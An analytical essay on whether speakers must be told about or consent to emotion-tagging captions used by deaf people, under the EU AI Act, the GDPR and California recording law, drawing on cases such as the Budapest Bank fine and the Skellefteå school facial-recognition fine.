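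The notice must come no later than a person's first exposure, so a tenant who joins 20 minutes late needs one too. The Act doesn't prescribe a form, and the Commission accepts text, standard icons, speech or a combination. Its examples are a pop-up before a computer game and a sign at every entrance to an exhibition room. The notice has to be clear, easy to distinguish from other information and accessible to disabled people, so a spoken announcement alone would not be enough for a deaf tenant. Putting the information in a manual, under layers of menus or in terms of use that people often don't read would not be enough either.

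Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people that they are exposed to an emotion recognition system, but not to explain why they use it or whether it also processes data for other purposes. "This call uses software that estimates emotion from your voice" would probably be enough. A tenant could read that sentence and still not know that the association planned to review the calls of people who sounded angry. Data protection law requires organisations to disclose such purposes and the recipients of the data, so a deployer will usually need to give this information too.

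The duty doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Giving notice doesn't make a system lawful, so a school can't avoid the education ban by putting up a sign about its dashboard. An organisation that fails to give notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority.

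An organisation may also not know that it has a duty, for example if it bought captioning software only to transcribe speech and overlooked an emotion feature added in an update. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *AI Transparency* (2026), advises organisations to audit the AI they already use to find out which systems the rules cover.

Article 50(3) doesn't cover every system that could infer emotion. The Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, so a captioning tool that uses an end-to-end model only to transcribe words probably falls outside the definition. An unused capability is not yet sensing, and a duty to announce everything a model could do would lead to notices that nobody reads. But a developer may be able to turn on emotion inference by changing an instruction, with no visible change to the captions. The duty to inform would then begin, although outsiders would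 find it hard to detect a breach.

Inference from words alone also falls outside the definition. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) studies software that predicts a person's next emotion mostly from text. The paper acknowledges this limit but still recommends telling the person being monitored when the setting is emotionally sensitive. *Sympatheia* (2026), which presents a voice assistant that adapts to its user's mood, excludes covert emotion sensing from its intended uses and recommends that people opt in. Both recommendations go further than Article 50(3).

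### Why nobody has to tell the friend

The largest gap is in private conversations. Article 50(3) applies only to deployers, and someone who uses an AI system in a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. A deaf adult who reads affective captions while talking to a friend therefore has no duty under Article 50(3) to tell the friend. The company that makes the captions has no such duty either, because it is subject to the Act as a provider. Article 50(1) does require providers to make sure that people know when they interact directly with an AI system, but the friend is talking to a person, and the Commission lists transcription tools among the systems that do not interact directly with anyone.

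The exclusion depends on the activity, not on who owns the phone. The Commission treats any professional or freelance activity as professional use. A deaf freelance designer who reads emotion captions in a client meeting would therefore probably be a deployer and have to tell the client, but she would not if she met the same person for dinner as a friend. A student who chooses his own captioning app looks more like a private user, since the Commission's examples of personal use include students who write homework with AI. A university that supplies the app and decides how students use it is the deployer.

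There are good reasons to exempt private users. A legal duty to announce the captions would force deaf people to disclose their deafness to every stranger they talked to, and enforcing it would mean policing conversations between friends. But a friend still has an interest in knowing, even if the law exempts the person reading the captions. Caption users can tell a friend in a few seconds that their captions also show tone, and they only need to say it once. It would be harder to tell a shop assistant, or several strangers in a fast conversation.

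Providers could make it easier to tell people about the analysis. A phone service could play a short message at the start of a call, and glasses could have an outward-facing sign that tone analysis is on. A plain indicator light, like the one that shows when Meta's camera glasses are filming, would show that a sensor is present but not what it does. Any such signal would also mark the wearer as someone who uses captions, so the wearer should have some say in its design. The Act doesn't require providers to offer such a signal.

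### The household exemption in data protection law

The GDPR has a similar exemption in Article 2(2)(c), which says the regulation does not apply when a person processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Using a phone to read a friend's emotion and keeping nothing would very likely qualify, so the GDPR wouldn't require the deaf adult to inform the friend either.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice suggest where the exemption ends. Both concern the GDPR's predecessor, which worded the exemption in nearly the same way. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had posted details about her colleagues on a website. The court held that this was not a private activity because anyone on the internet could read them. A caption reader who publicly posts a screenshot of a friend's line tagged "angry" would probably lose the exemption for the same reason.

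The 2014 *Ryneš* case concerned a Czech man who fixed a security camera to his house after attacks on his family. The camera also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The court decided that his recording was not purely personal because it covered a public space. The ruling could affect someone whose captioning glasses save the voices of strangers in the street. It less clearly affects live captions that disappear after a few seconds, and the court has not considered a device that gives a disabled person access to speech.

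The exemption protects only the private user. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing when they process the data themselves. If a captioning company analyses the friend's voice on its servers, it may have to give the friend information, though it usually has no way to contact them. If the phone does all the processing, the company may receive no data and have nothing to disclose. Processing on the device is better for the friend's privacy, but it can mean that nobody has a legal duty to tell the friend about it.

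### What Budapest Bank did not tell its callers

A Hungarian case from 2022 shows how data protection law treats an organisation that analyses emotion without properly telling people. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls and used software to search them for keywords and estimate the speakers' emotional state. The bank used the results to decide which customers to call back, according to DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022). The law firm CMS reports in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* that the bank also used them to prevent complaints and rate the work of staff who handled the calls. The software stored the keywords and estimated emotions with each call, and staff could replay the calls in the software for up to 45 days.

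Hungary's data protection authority came across the analysis while looking into something else. It opened an investigation in 2021 because the bank had not clearly informed callers, according to SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine* (2022). The investigation covered calls from May 2018 to September 2021. Conformally, a compliance website, adds that the bank did not tell callers that one purpose was to keep them as customers, so they could not object. A caller could therefore have known about the recording without knowing what the software did with it or why.

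A clearer recorded message at the start of each call would have met only some of the authority's objections. It also found that the bank had no valid legal basis, had not weighed its own interests against its customers' rights and lacked adequate safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). On 8 February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, its highest GDPR fine up to then, and ordered the bank to make the processing lawful within 60 days.

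If a bank did the same today, Article 50(3) would require it to tell callers about the emotion inference, even if the software ran only after they hung up. The bank could meet that duty without mentioning customer retention, but the GDPR would still require it to tell callers about that purpose.

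## Whose consent is needed, and when it is valid

Captioning apps usually get consent by having the user accept terms of use during installation. The user, who benefits from the emotion tags, can read the terms, refuse them or delete the app later. A friend whose voice the app analyses never sees the terms, so this process does not get consent from the person the tags describe.

This can happen even when developers take consent seriously. *A Multimodal Emotion Sensing Platform for Building Emotion-Aware Applications* (McDuff, Rowan and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft software that estimated emotion from a computer user's face, voice and words. A form shown at installation listed everything the software would log. Users could stop it at any time, and it stored no raw sound or video. But it logged an estimated expression for every face in front of the camera, so a colleague who leaned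 over the desk would have been logged without seeing the form.

The terms of recording apps often make the user responsible for getting any consent the law requires. These terms place a duty on the caption reader but do not inform the friend. The reader also cannot consent for the friend, because one adult has no authority to give away another's privacy.

### What makes a yes valid

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd compares consent to magic because it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. But consent is valid only under certain conditions. American judges set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947 after trying doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi camps. It requires that research subjects be capable of consenting, know enough to decide, choose freely and be free to stop.

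The GDPR's test is similar. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains each condition in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Because of its household exemption, the GDPR probably doesn't bind a deaf adult talking to a friend, but its consent conditions are still a useful guide to what the friend is owed.

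Adults, such as a friend or lecturer, are usually competent to decide about emotion tags, though it would be better not to ask someone who is drunk or in shock. But a recorded meeting may pick up a participant's six-year-old in the next room, who can't consent, and most of the people a school dashboard analyses are children. The GDPR sets an age of consent only for online services offered directly to children. The age is 16, but a country can lower it to 13.

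Speakers need to be told more than that captions are in use. The EDPB's minimum list of information includes who is responsible for the data, the purpose of each use, the type of data and the right to withdraw. A friend who says yes to "Do you mind if I use captions?" has agreed only to have their words captioned. Adding "They also guess your mood, and the company gets the sound" takes a few seconds and lets the friend make an informed decision. The EDPB's list doesn't include accuracy, but a speaker might accept an emotion tag that is usually right and refuse one that often mistakes a raised voice for anger. A university or school that asks for consent should therefore disclose the error rate for voices or faces like those it plans to analyse.

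Specific consent means a separate choice for each purpose. In a recorded meeting, a participant might accept live tags for a deaf colleague but not tags in the saved transcript, and might object even more to a manager using them in a staff review. Consent given through a single "I agree" button for all three would be invalid. In an example from the EDPB, a cable television company that has its subscribers' consent to use their viewing habits for film suggestions must ask again before letting other companies target advertisements with the same data. This requirement is meant to prevent function creep, the later use of data for a new purpose.

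Under the GDPR, consent must also be unambiguous, which requires a statement or some other clear action. A participant who stays on a video call after a banner appears has received notice but has not consented.

### Whether the speaker is free to refuse

Consent is not freely given if people feel compelled to agree or suffer for refusing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) doubts that employees can usually refuse an employer without fearing the consequences, and gives workplace cameras as an example. The same doubts apply to a lecturer whose university asks for consent to affective captions, and to most people in a recorded meeting at work.

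The EDPB does allow exceptions. In one of its examples, a film crew shoots in part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere, without penalty, until the filming ends. A meeting could work similarly if participants could choose plain captions for their own speech and managers couldn't see who had done so.

A friend faces a different pressure, because it is awkward to refuse a deaf person something that helps her follow the conversation. Many people will agree out of sympathy. That doesn't make their consent invalid, because her difficulty is a good reason to agree and she isn't threatening them. A lecturer may feel the same sympathy, but is also under pressure because the head of department could hear about a refusal.

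A university might avoid this problem by not relying on consent. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and the EDPB thinks the others generally suit public authorities better. A university could argue, for example, that it needs the captions to meet its duties to disabled students. But it then shouldn't send the lecturer a consent form as a courtesy. The EDPB considers it fundamentally unfair to present processing as based on consent when it has another basis, since people would think they had a choice they don't have.

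### Changing one's mind in mid-conversation

Under the GDPR, it must be as easy to withdraw consent as to give it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a music festival breaks this rule by letting ticket buyers agree to marketing with one click but making them phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw. Suppose a friend agrees to affective captions at the start of dinner, but an hour later the conversation turns to the friend's divorce and they no longer want a tag on every sentence. Asking "Can you turn the tone off?" should be enough. A lecturer who agreed on a form in September and has to email the disability office to change her mind has no practical way to withdraw during a lecture.

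When someone withdraws consent, an organisation must stop the processing and must delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them, but its earlier processing remains lawful. It can't quietly switch to a different legal ground and carry on. At dinner there may be no data left to delete, but the deaf friend has already read an hour of emotion tags and can't forget them.

When a speaker withdraws consent, the timing can be revealing. If a manager's emotion tags disappear just as someone asks about redundancies, everyone reading the captions may draw the same conclusion. Gaps would reveal less if they were common. The classroom captions that Ubur and colleagues tested in 2026 already hid low-confidence tags, so a missing tag could just mean the software was unsure.

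When a speaker withdraws consent to affective captions, the deaf reader is the one who loses information. This differs from the EDPB's example of a lifestyle app that works less well once its user revokes access to the phone's motion sensor. There the user's decision disadvantages the user herself, and the EDPB concludes that her original consent was never valid. If one switch controls both words and tone in captions, a speaker's withdrawal cuts the reader off from the whole conversation, and most speakers would feel unable to withdraw. Captioning tools should therefore have separate switches for words and tone.

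### Thirty people and one microphone

A microphone in the middle of a table picks up everyone. Suppose an organiser turns on emotion tags only if everybody agrees. If n people decide independently and each agrees with probability p, the probability that they all agree is pⁿ. For 30 people and p = 0.95, that is about 0.21. A deaf participant would get tags in about one such meeting in five, even though only 1.5 people per meeting object on average.

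| Number of speakers | Each agrees with probability 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |

Real colleagues don't decide independently, so the share of meetings that reach full agreement would depend on how objectors are distributed. It could be as high as 95% if they were concentrated in the same meetings, or zero if every meeting had at least one. Social pressure also raises the share, because the last person will find it hard to say no after 29 others have said yes aloud. Agreement that the organiser gets this way is less freely given.

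Requiring everyone to agree also gives one person a veto over tags for the other 29. Each speaker has authority only over their own voice, so consent doesn't require unanimity. The software can instead show tags only for the speakers who agree. With the same probabilities, an average of 28.5 of the 30 speakers would have tags.

Leaving out people who refuse emotion labelling is fairly easy on a video call if each participant's sound arrives separately. With one microphone in a room, the software has to work out who is speaking. If it does this by storing the voices of people who refuse, they have to provide a voiceprint to avoid a mood label. The GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, and explicit consent is one of the few grounds for processing such data. A person who refused the mood label could reasonably refuse the voiceprint too.

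Registering the people who agree would be better. The software would then tag only the voices it recognises and treat everyone else, including visitors, as having refused. It would still have to compare unfamiliar voices with the registered ones, but it could discard the result immediately. Some mistakes would remain. If the software mistook objectors for registered speakers in 4% of their sentences, an objector who spoke 50 sentences would get about two unwanted tags.

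In a lecture, a clip-on microphone mainly picks up the lecturer, so the university may need little or no consent from students who ask questions. However, their questions won't have tone captions.

The software also has to exclude people who object before it infers any emotions. If it analyses everyone and then hides the objectors' results, it has still done what they refused, and an administrator may be able to see the hidden tags.

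### Having to ask before every conversation

If deaf people had to ask before using captions that show a speaker's tone, they would have to explain their hearing and their software to colleagues, shop assistants and bus drivers. If a deaf woman spoke to 12 people in a day and each explanation took 20 seconds, explaining would take only four minutes, but she would disclose her disability 12 times, often to strangers. Some people would refuse, and others might treat her differently afterwards.

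An outward-facing symbol on her glasses would save her the explanation but not the disclosure, and people would have to learn what the symbol meant. Someone who understands it and keeps chatting at a party has probably accepted the analysis, at least in the ordinary moral sense. The same can't be assumed of a patient at a clinic's reception desk, who has to talk to the receptionist even if the receptionist's glasses show the symbol.

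Products could also leave tone off by default. The wearer would then get the words from everyone and turn on tone only with people who had agreed, so nobody would be analysed by accident. Google turns tone on by default in Expressive Captions. But with tone off, the wearer would go without it when talking to strangers, whose manner she knows least well.

With standing permission, a friend agrees once and the app saves that choice. On a phone call, the app could attach the permission to the caller's number, so it wouldn't need a voiceprint. The permission shouldn't last forever. The EDPB recommends renewing consent at appropriate intervals, and new consent is necessary if the processing changes considerably. An update that started sending a friend's voice to a company's servers should therefore cancel the old permission.

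Speakers could also give permission before anyone asks, perhaps through a phone setting or a line in a staff profile. A university could ask all its lecturers each September whether they accept tone captions, without naming a student. This would spread the work of asking among people who don't have a disability to disclose, and a lecturer who refused would not be refusing a particular deaf student. It wouldn't help with a brief exchange at a ticket counter. There, if the device keeps nothing, the analysis is probably a smaller burden on the clerk than asking permission would be on the deaf customer.

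### US laws on recording conversations

Federal law and most US states allow a person to record a conversation if one party to it consents. The caption reader is a party, so her consent is enough. California and several other states require consent from everyone. *Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024) makes it a crime to use an electronic amplifying or recording device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A first offence can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both.

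A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably suggest that someone in it wants it to stay between the parties. The law excludes public gatherings and conversations in which people could expect to be overheard or recorded. A quiet talk in a friend's kitchen is likely to be confidential, while a shout across a restaurant probably isn't.

California's law also exempts "hearing aids and similar devices" that people with impaired hearing use to overcome the impairment and permit "the hearing of sounds ordinarily audible to the human ear". Because captions let people read speech rather than hear it, a court that followed the wording closely might not exempt them, while one that looked at the exemption's purpose might. Emotion tags would be harder to include, because a label such as "sad" is a conclusion drawn from an audible sound, such as a flat voice.

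The rule is stricter for mobile and cordless phones, where all parties must consent to a recording even if the call isn't confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP, 2021). That rule is in a separate section of the code, and the text of the hearing-aid exemption covers only Section 632. But Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)* lists hearing aids as an exemption from the whole act, so the sources conflict, and the exemption may not apply when a deaf caller uses a mobile phone.

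It is also unclear whether live captions count as a recording. Software that holds two seconds of sound and then deletes it may not be recording in the usual sense, but a saved transcript is much closer to a recording. The safest course in California is to tell everyone, even where asking feels burdensome, because Section 632 does not cover anyone who all parties know is overhearing or recording.

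Recording laws are a poor substitute for consent to emotion inference, because they cover recording a conversation but not what someone infers from it. Budapest Bank's callers could have agreed to be recorded without knowing that the bank would analyze their emotions.

### Pupils who can't go elsewhere

The best-known European decision on consent to classroom sensing concerns facial recognition, not emotion inference. An upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tested facial recognition to record attendance. The trial covered 22 pupils and lasted three weeks, according to Privacy International's *Swedish school fined for facial recognition use*. Teachers usually spent 10 minutes per class on the register, and the school board claimed that automating it would save 17,280 hours of work, according to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in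 school*. The pupils and their parents had all consented, according to Hunton's *Swedish Data Protection Authority Issues First Fine Under GDPR*.

In August 2019 the regulator nevertheless fined the municipality 200,000 kronor, about €20,000. It held that the pupils' consent was invalid because of the clear imbalance between them and the school, according to the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). It also found that the school hadn't assessed the risks adequately and could have taken attendance in less intrusive ways. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reports that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm rejected an appeal in June 2021 and agreed that the consent wasn't voluntary.

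The Administrative Court of Marseille took a similar view in 2020 of facial recognition gates planned for French high schools. It held that pupils couldn't freely consent because the school administration had authority over them, as Biometric Update's *French high court rules against biometric facial recognition use in high schools* explains. The pupils in these cases were teenagers and could probably understand what the cameras did. A mood dashboard would involve the same imbalance of power, and its results would be more personal and harder for a pupil to check than an attendance record.

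*Consent in Schools*, a December 2026 report by the London campaign group Privacy International, explains why families have so little choice. Most countries make some schooling compulsory, and parents who keep a child out of school may face prosecution. The same authority may run other local schools with the same technology, and others may charge fees or be religious. A family may also depend on a school's provision for a disabled child. Home schooling requires time, money and skills that many parents don't have.

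The EDPB says a company can't show that consent is freely given by pointing to an equivalent service from a competitor, partly because people's freedom would then depend on what other companies chose to do. By the same reasoning, a school shouldn't be able to show that consent is freely given by pointing to another school 15 kilometres away.

Refusing can also have worse consequences for a child than an inconvenient journey. Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools* (November 2026) includes a face-scan attendance system in Karnataka, India, that is tied to free meals. A parent who relies on those meals cannot easily object to the scan.

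Schools can still rely on consent for some things. The EDPB thinks that pupils can freely decide whether a student magazine may print their photographs, as long as refusing doesn't affect their education. An emotion dashboard seems unlikely to meet that condition. If it helps teachers notice pupils who are struggling, pupils who refuse will get less help, and if refusing makes no difference, the school has little reason to analyse the other pupils.

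### Parents' consent and the child's own view

Schools often ask parents for consent. *She's a child, my decision* is a small study based on 2017 interviews with parents in North-East England about their family's privacy. Many saw themselves as mainly responsible for protecting it. They frequently let schools use their children's information without asking the children, even those who could express a view.

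The UK Department for Education's *Privacy notice explanation* states that children have the same rights over their personal data as adults, but it gives schools a template for seeking consent from parents and carers. A school could follow the template without finding out what its pupils think.

US rules for research on children generally require a parent's permission and also the child's own agreement, called "assent", if the child is able to give it. Failing to object does not count as assent. A school that took this approach would explain the dashboard to pupils in words they understood, ask each of them privately and accept a refusal even if the parents had given permission.

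Asking children themselves is particularly important for emotion inference, because a pupil may be hiding a feeling from a parent. A 15-year-old who is miserable about her parents' separation may not want her teacher to know, and may want even less for the teacher to ring home about it. A consent form signed by her mother can't represent her interest in deciding whom to tell.

If a parent and child disagree about a mood dashboard, the school should normally follow whichever of them refuses. Parents sometimes have good reason to overrule a child's refusal, for example of a vaccination, but only when there is a clear benefit that the child is too young to appreciate. The evidence on mood dashboards doesn't show such a benefit.

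### What surveys show

The probability of 0.95 in the meeting example may be too high. University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a US survey of nearly 600 people about emotion-inferring AI in 11 settings, including education, health care and the workplace. Comfort was low in every setting, though highest in health care. People were somewhat more comfortable with systems that detect happiness and surprise. The university's summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't provide a better estimate for the calculation.

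People with disabilities were significantly less comfortable than others, which complicates any claim that emotion inference serves disabled people in general. The summary is less clear about ethnicity, as it lists minorities among the less comfortable groups but also reports that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings.

The survey measured general attitudes rather than responses to a specific request. Its settings included border control, job interviews and children's toys, but not captions for a deaf person. Someone who dislikes emotion inference at a border could well accept it in a deaf friend's captions. Feeling comfortable with emotion inference in general also doesn't amount to consent to any particular use of it.

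Better accuracy might not persuade people to agree. In interviews for *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy in Emotion Recognition*, social media users found even accurate inferences uncomfortable and saw them as a threat to their agency. In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) studied how US workers see the technology and concluded that it can enforce an employer's expectations about displayed emotion, such as smiling while upset. A worker who worries about this may still click "agree" before a recorded meeting because refusing would also look like the wrong attitude.

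There is less evidence about pupils. McStay and Bakir's *Emotional AI Survey, UK* covered ten uses in 2022, including education, but all 2,068 respondents were adults. Adults' opinions, including parents', can't establish what the children in a classroom would accept.

### Whether consent is the right test

The view that valid consent is all that matters works well for two friends, but in a group each person's agreement affects those who refuse. On this view, if 30 adults freely agree to emotion tags in a meeting, they have no complaint, and a regulator who stops them is treating them like children. But when 28 colleagues have tags, the remaining two may look as though they have something to hide. They will find it harder to refuse next time, even if everyone else chose freely.

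Under EU data protection law, consent is not enough on its own. The EDPB says that even valid consent doesn't justify collecting data that a purpose doesn't require. Privacy International adds that organisations must assess whether high-risk processing is necessary and proportionate before they begin. By this standard, Skellefteå's cameras would have needed a better justification even if every pupil had been free to refuse, because a teacher could have taken attendance by calling out names.

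The further claim that consent is always necessary is harder to defend. Sign language interpreters convey a speaker's irritation without asking, and the GDPR has five legal grounds besides consent. Requiring consent makes most sense when the software reveals more than a listener would notice, or when someone will keep the result or pass it on. For an emotion tag that stays on a friend's glasses for three seconds, it is probably enough that the speaker knows about it and can easily object.

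Critics of consent argue that it is the wrong test where power is unequal, because people will agree to things they don't want. They would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Mohammad similarly recommends asking who benefits from automating emotion recognition and whether it will shift power. A classroom dashboard gives teachers more knowledge about pupils they already have authority over, and a signed consent form doesn't correct that imbalance.

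This approach risks paternalism. A lecturer who would gladly help a deaf student shouldn't lose the choice just because she has an employer. The EDPB's examples of the film crew and the student magazine suggest a way to preserve that choice, since in both, people can refuse without penalty. A university could let its disability office handle the lecturer's answer, keep that answer from her department and show the tags only to the student. A school can't separate the roles like this for a dashboard, because the teacher who reads the pupils' moods also marks their work and would notice who had opted out.

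## What EU law forbids in education, and where captions of a lecturer fall

EU law can bar a university from providing affective captions of a lecturer even if she freely agrees to them. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and it has no exception for consent. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. An organisation that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each EU country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, and these include most schools and many universities.

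The fullest explanation of the ban is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission approved the text in February 2025 and adopted the guidelines that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a page on an Italian legal website. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Read together with the Act's definitions, they give the ban five conditions, and a case has to satisfy all of them:

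1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. It infers them from biometric data.
4. This happens in a workplace or an education institution.
5. The purpose is neither medical nor related to safety.

### Who the ban binds

datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, a Swiss summary of the guidelines, explains that a company places a system on the market when it lets customers reach it through an API (a connection between their software and the company's). An organisation that builds a system and starts using it in-house puts it into service, and "use" includes misuse that the provider could not have foreseen. A university therefore can't avoid the ban by writing its own captioning software or by using a consumer app against the app's terms.

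The same software is often lawful or unlawful depending on what the institution does. In one of the European Commission's examples, a person studying alone can learn a language with an app that recognises emotions, but an education institution may not require its students to use it. Google offers Expressive Captions to phone owners in general, so it probably hasn't placed a system for universities on the market. As with the duty to inform, the Act probably doesn't bind a deaf student who switches the captions on, but it does bind a university that supplies them. It is less clear whether the Act binds a university whose disability office only recommends an app.

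The Act also doesn't apply to systems that exist solely for scientific research. Universities can probably continue laboratory studies of affective captions, but this exemption wouldn't cover a prototype they kept running as a regular service.

### Watching students without inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) mentions only systems that "infer" emotions, which the European Commission distinguishes from identifying them. Software identifies an emotion if it matches a voice to a pattern that someone has programmed in, and infers one if it has learned from data how to detect emotions. The Commission applies the ban to both, including older tools with hand-written rules, because Recital 44 mentions both.

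School examples in the guidelines distinguish observing students from inferring their emotions. An institution may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. During an online exam, it may use software that tracks where students look to catch them using forbidden material. The ban applies if that software also detects that a student is anxious or emotionally aroused. Software that detects students talking to each other on their phones during an online lecture falls outside the ban because it doesn't infer emotions.

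Article 5(1)(f) restricts inferring emotions in classrooms, not surveillance in general. A school could use software to track a pupil's eyes for an hour without breaking this rule, but could not use it to infer that she was bored. Many people would find the tracking at least as intrusive as the inference. Data protection law still applies to the tracking, and the Act has separate high-risk rules for software that monitors cheating.

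In *Teaching without emotions*, Mateusz Kupiec, a researcher and privacy lawyer in Poland, argues that the ban should also cover exam software that concludes a student probably intends to look away from the screen. He says Article 5(1)(f) explicitly covers intentions, but its text refers only to emotions, and the Commission's eye-tracking example also counts against his reading.

### Two definitions of biometric data

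Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement, so a pitch curve from a lecture counts as biometric data under the Act even if nobody could recognise the lecturer from it.

The Commission uses the AI Act's definition of biometric data for the ban and the GDPR's for data protection. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that this appears to disregard Recital 14 of the AI Act, which calls for reading the concept in the light of the GDPR. If a court required the data to allow unique identification, as the GDPR does, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban. A court probably won't require this, because the legislators left it out of the Act's definition and whether software can identify a pupil has little to do with the harm of inferring the pupil's mood.

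The difference matters more for the protection of sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Biometric data are covered only when they are processed to identify someone uniquely, and emotions are not on the list. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Hungarian authority in the Budapest Bank case treated the data from callers' voices as ordinary personal data that needed extra scrutiny because of the risks of AI, and did not explicitly classify them as biometric data under Article 9.

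| Data from a captioned lecture | Biometric data under the AI Act? | Special category under the GDPR? |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and loudness curves used to infer emotion | Yes | Usually not |
| A stored voiceprint used to recognise the lecturer | Yes | Yes |
| The transcript | No | Only if the words reveal something sensitive, such as an illness |
| The tag "sad" | Comes from biometric data | Usually not, unless it reveals something about health |

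A university that stores voiceprints so its software can skip people who object to emotion tags may thus face stricter data protection rules than one that tags everybody. This is awkward, because the first university is trying harder to respect people's wishes.

### Weak science or unequal power

Recital 44 justifies the ban by both the weak science behind emotion recognition and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Some commentators worry that the ban relies too heavily on the weak science and could lose its basis once models improve. Kupiec replies that the ban rests mainly on the imbalance of power. In his view, even a perfectly accurate system would let an institution use students' emotions to govern them in ways they could hardly see or contest. The Future of Privacy Forum also regards the imbalance of power as the main reason for the ban.

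The scope of the ban largely supports them. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger but not its employees'. The employer's power over its staff can explain this difference, but doubts about accuracy can't, because a model is not especially inaccurate on employees.

Power doesn't fully explain what the law forbids, though. In *AI Act Implementation Toolkit*, a guide for member organisations of the European Disability Forum, Noori (2025) points out that police and immigration authorities can still use emotion recognition. They have at least as much power over a suspect or an asylum seeker as a university has over a lecturer.

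The ban appears to be a political compromise. It was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The EU's data protection bodies called emotion inference "highly undesirable" and wanted a general ban, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. The legislators banned it only at work and in education.

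The two reasons lead to different views of a captioned lecture. If the problem is weak science, a false "irritated" tag is as bad on a deaf student's screen as on a manager's. But if the problem is power, it matters who reads the tag. A student normally has less power than a lecturer, so tags that only the student sees do little to increase the university's control. They do more to increase it if the head of department can open them too.

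### How the conditions apply to a lecture

Suppose a university buys software that adds tags such as "amused" and "irritated" to live captions, and gives it to one deaf student for a term. The lecturer has agreed, and nobody else sees the tags. The university is using a system that infers emotions from a voice, so the case meets the first three conditions.

Captioning a lecturer's emotions also meets the fourth condition, because the European Commission defines a workplace broadly, as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for their employer or for an organisation they are affiliated to. This includes contractors, trainees and volunteers, so a guest speaker has the same protection as a professor. If the microphone picks up a student's question, the software also infers the emotion of a student in an education institution. In the Commission's example of an institution that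 uses emotion recognition on both teachers and students, the workplace part of the ban covers the teachers and the education part covers the students.

A member of the public who asks a question at an open lecture is neither a worker nor a student. They are closer to the call-centre customer, whom the ban doesn't protect. The university could use this distinction only if the software separated that person's voice from the others.

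The university therefore may not provide the tags unless their purpose is medical or related to safety. The safety exception does not apply here, because the Commission limits it to protecting life and health.

### Whether access for deaf students is a medical reason

The university's best defence is an example in the February 2025 text of the European Commission's guidelines. Under the medical exception, employers and schools could use emotion recognition to assist people with autism and to "improve accessibility for those who are blind or deaf". According to a footnote, such systems could help employees or pupils understand the emotions of colleagues and others. This is very close to affective captions, in which software analyses the speaker to help a deaf person.

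However, the same guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exception. They limit therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, the label by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. An ordinary captioning app is not such a device, so it could fit the accessibility example and still not meet this requirement.

The two passages could be consistent if accessibility is a medical reason separate from therapy and the CE requirement applies only to therapy. This reading gives the example about deaf people a function, but it stretches the word "medical". Many deaf people don't regard deafness as a medical problem, and a student who wants to know whether her lecturer is joking is not receiving treatment.

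Alternatively, the captioning tool may itself have to be a medical device. EU medical device law covers products intended to compensate for a disability, such as hearing aids. A captioning company could try to qualify by declaring the same purpose, but it would then need clinical evidence that its product works, which the caption studies so far don't provide.

Kupiec takes "medical" in the exception to mean healthcare for the person concerned, such as prevention, diagnosis or treatment. If that person is the one whose emotions the system infers, captions would not qualify for the exception, because they do nothing for the lecturer's health.

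The first reconciliation seems the most natural reading of the guidelines, since the Commission would probably not have mentioned deaf people if ordinary access tools could never qualify. But a court could find that the Commission had gone beyond the wording of the Act. Disability organisations would be well placed to ask for clarification, though those relying on Noori's summary of the ban would learn only that it has medical and safety exceptions, because the summary omits the example about deaf people.

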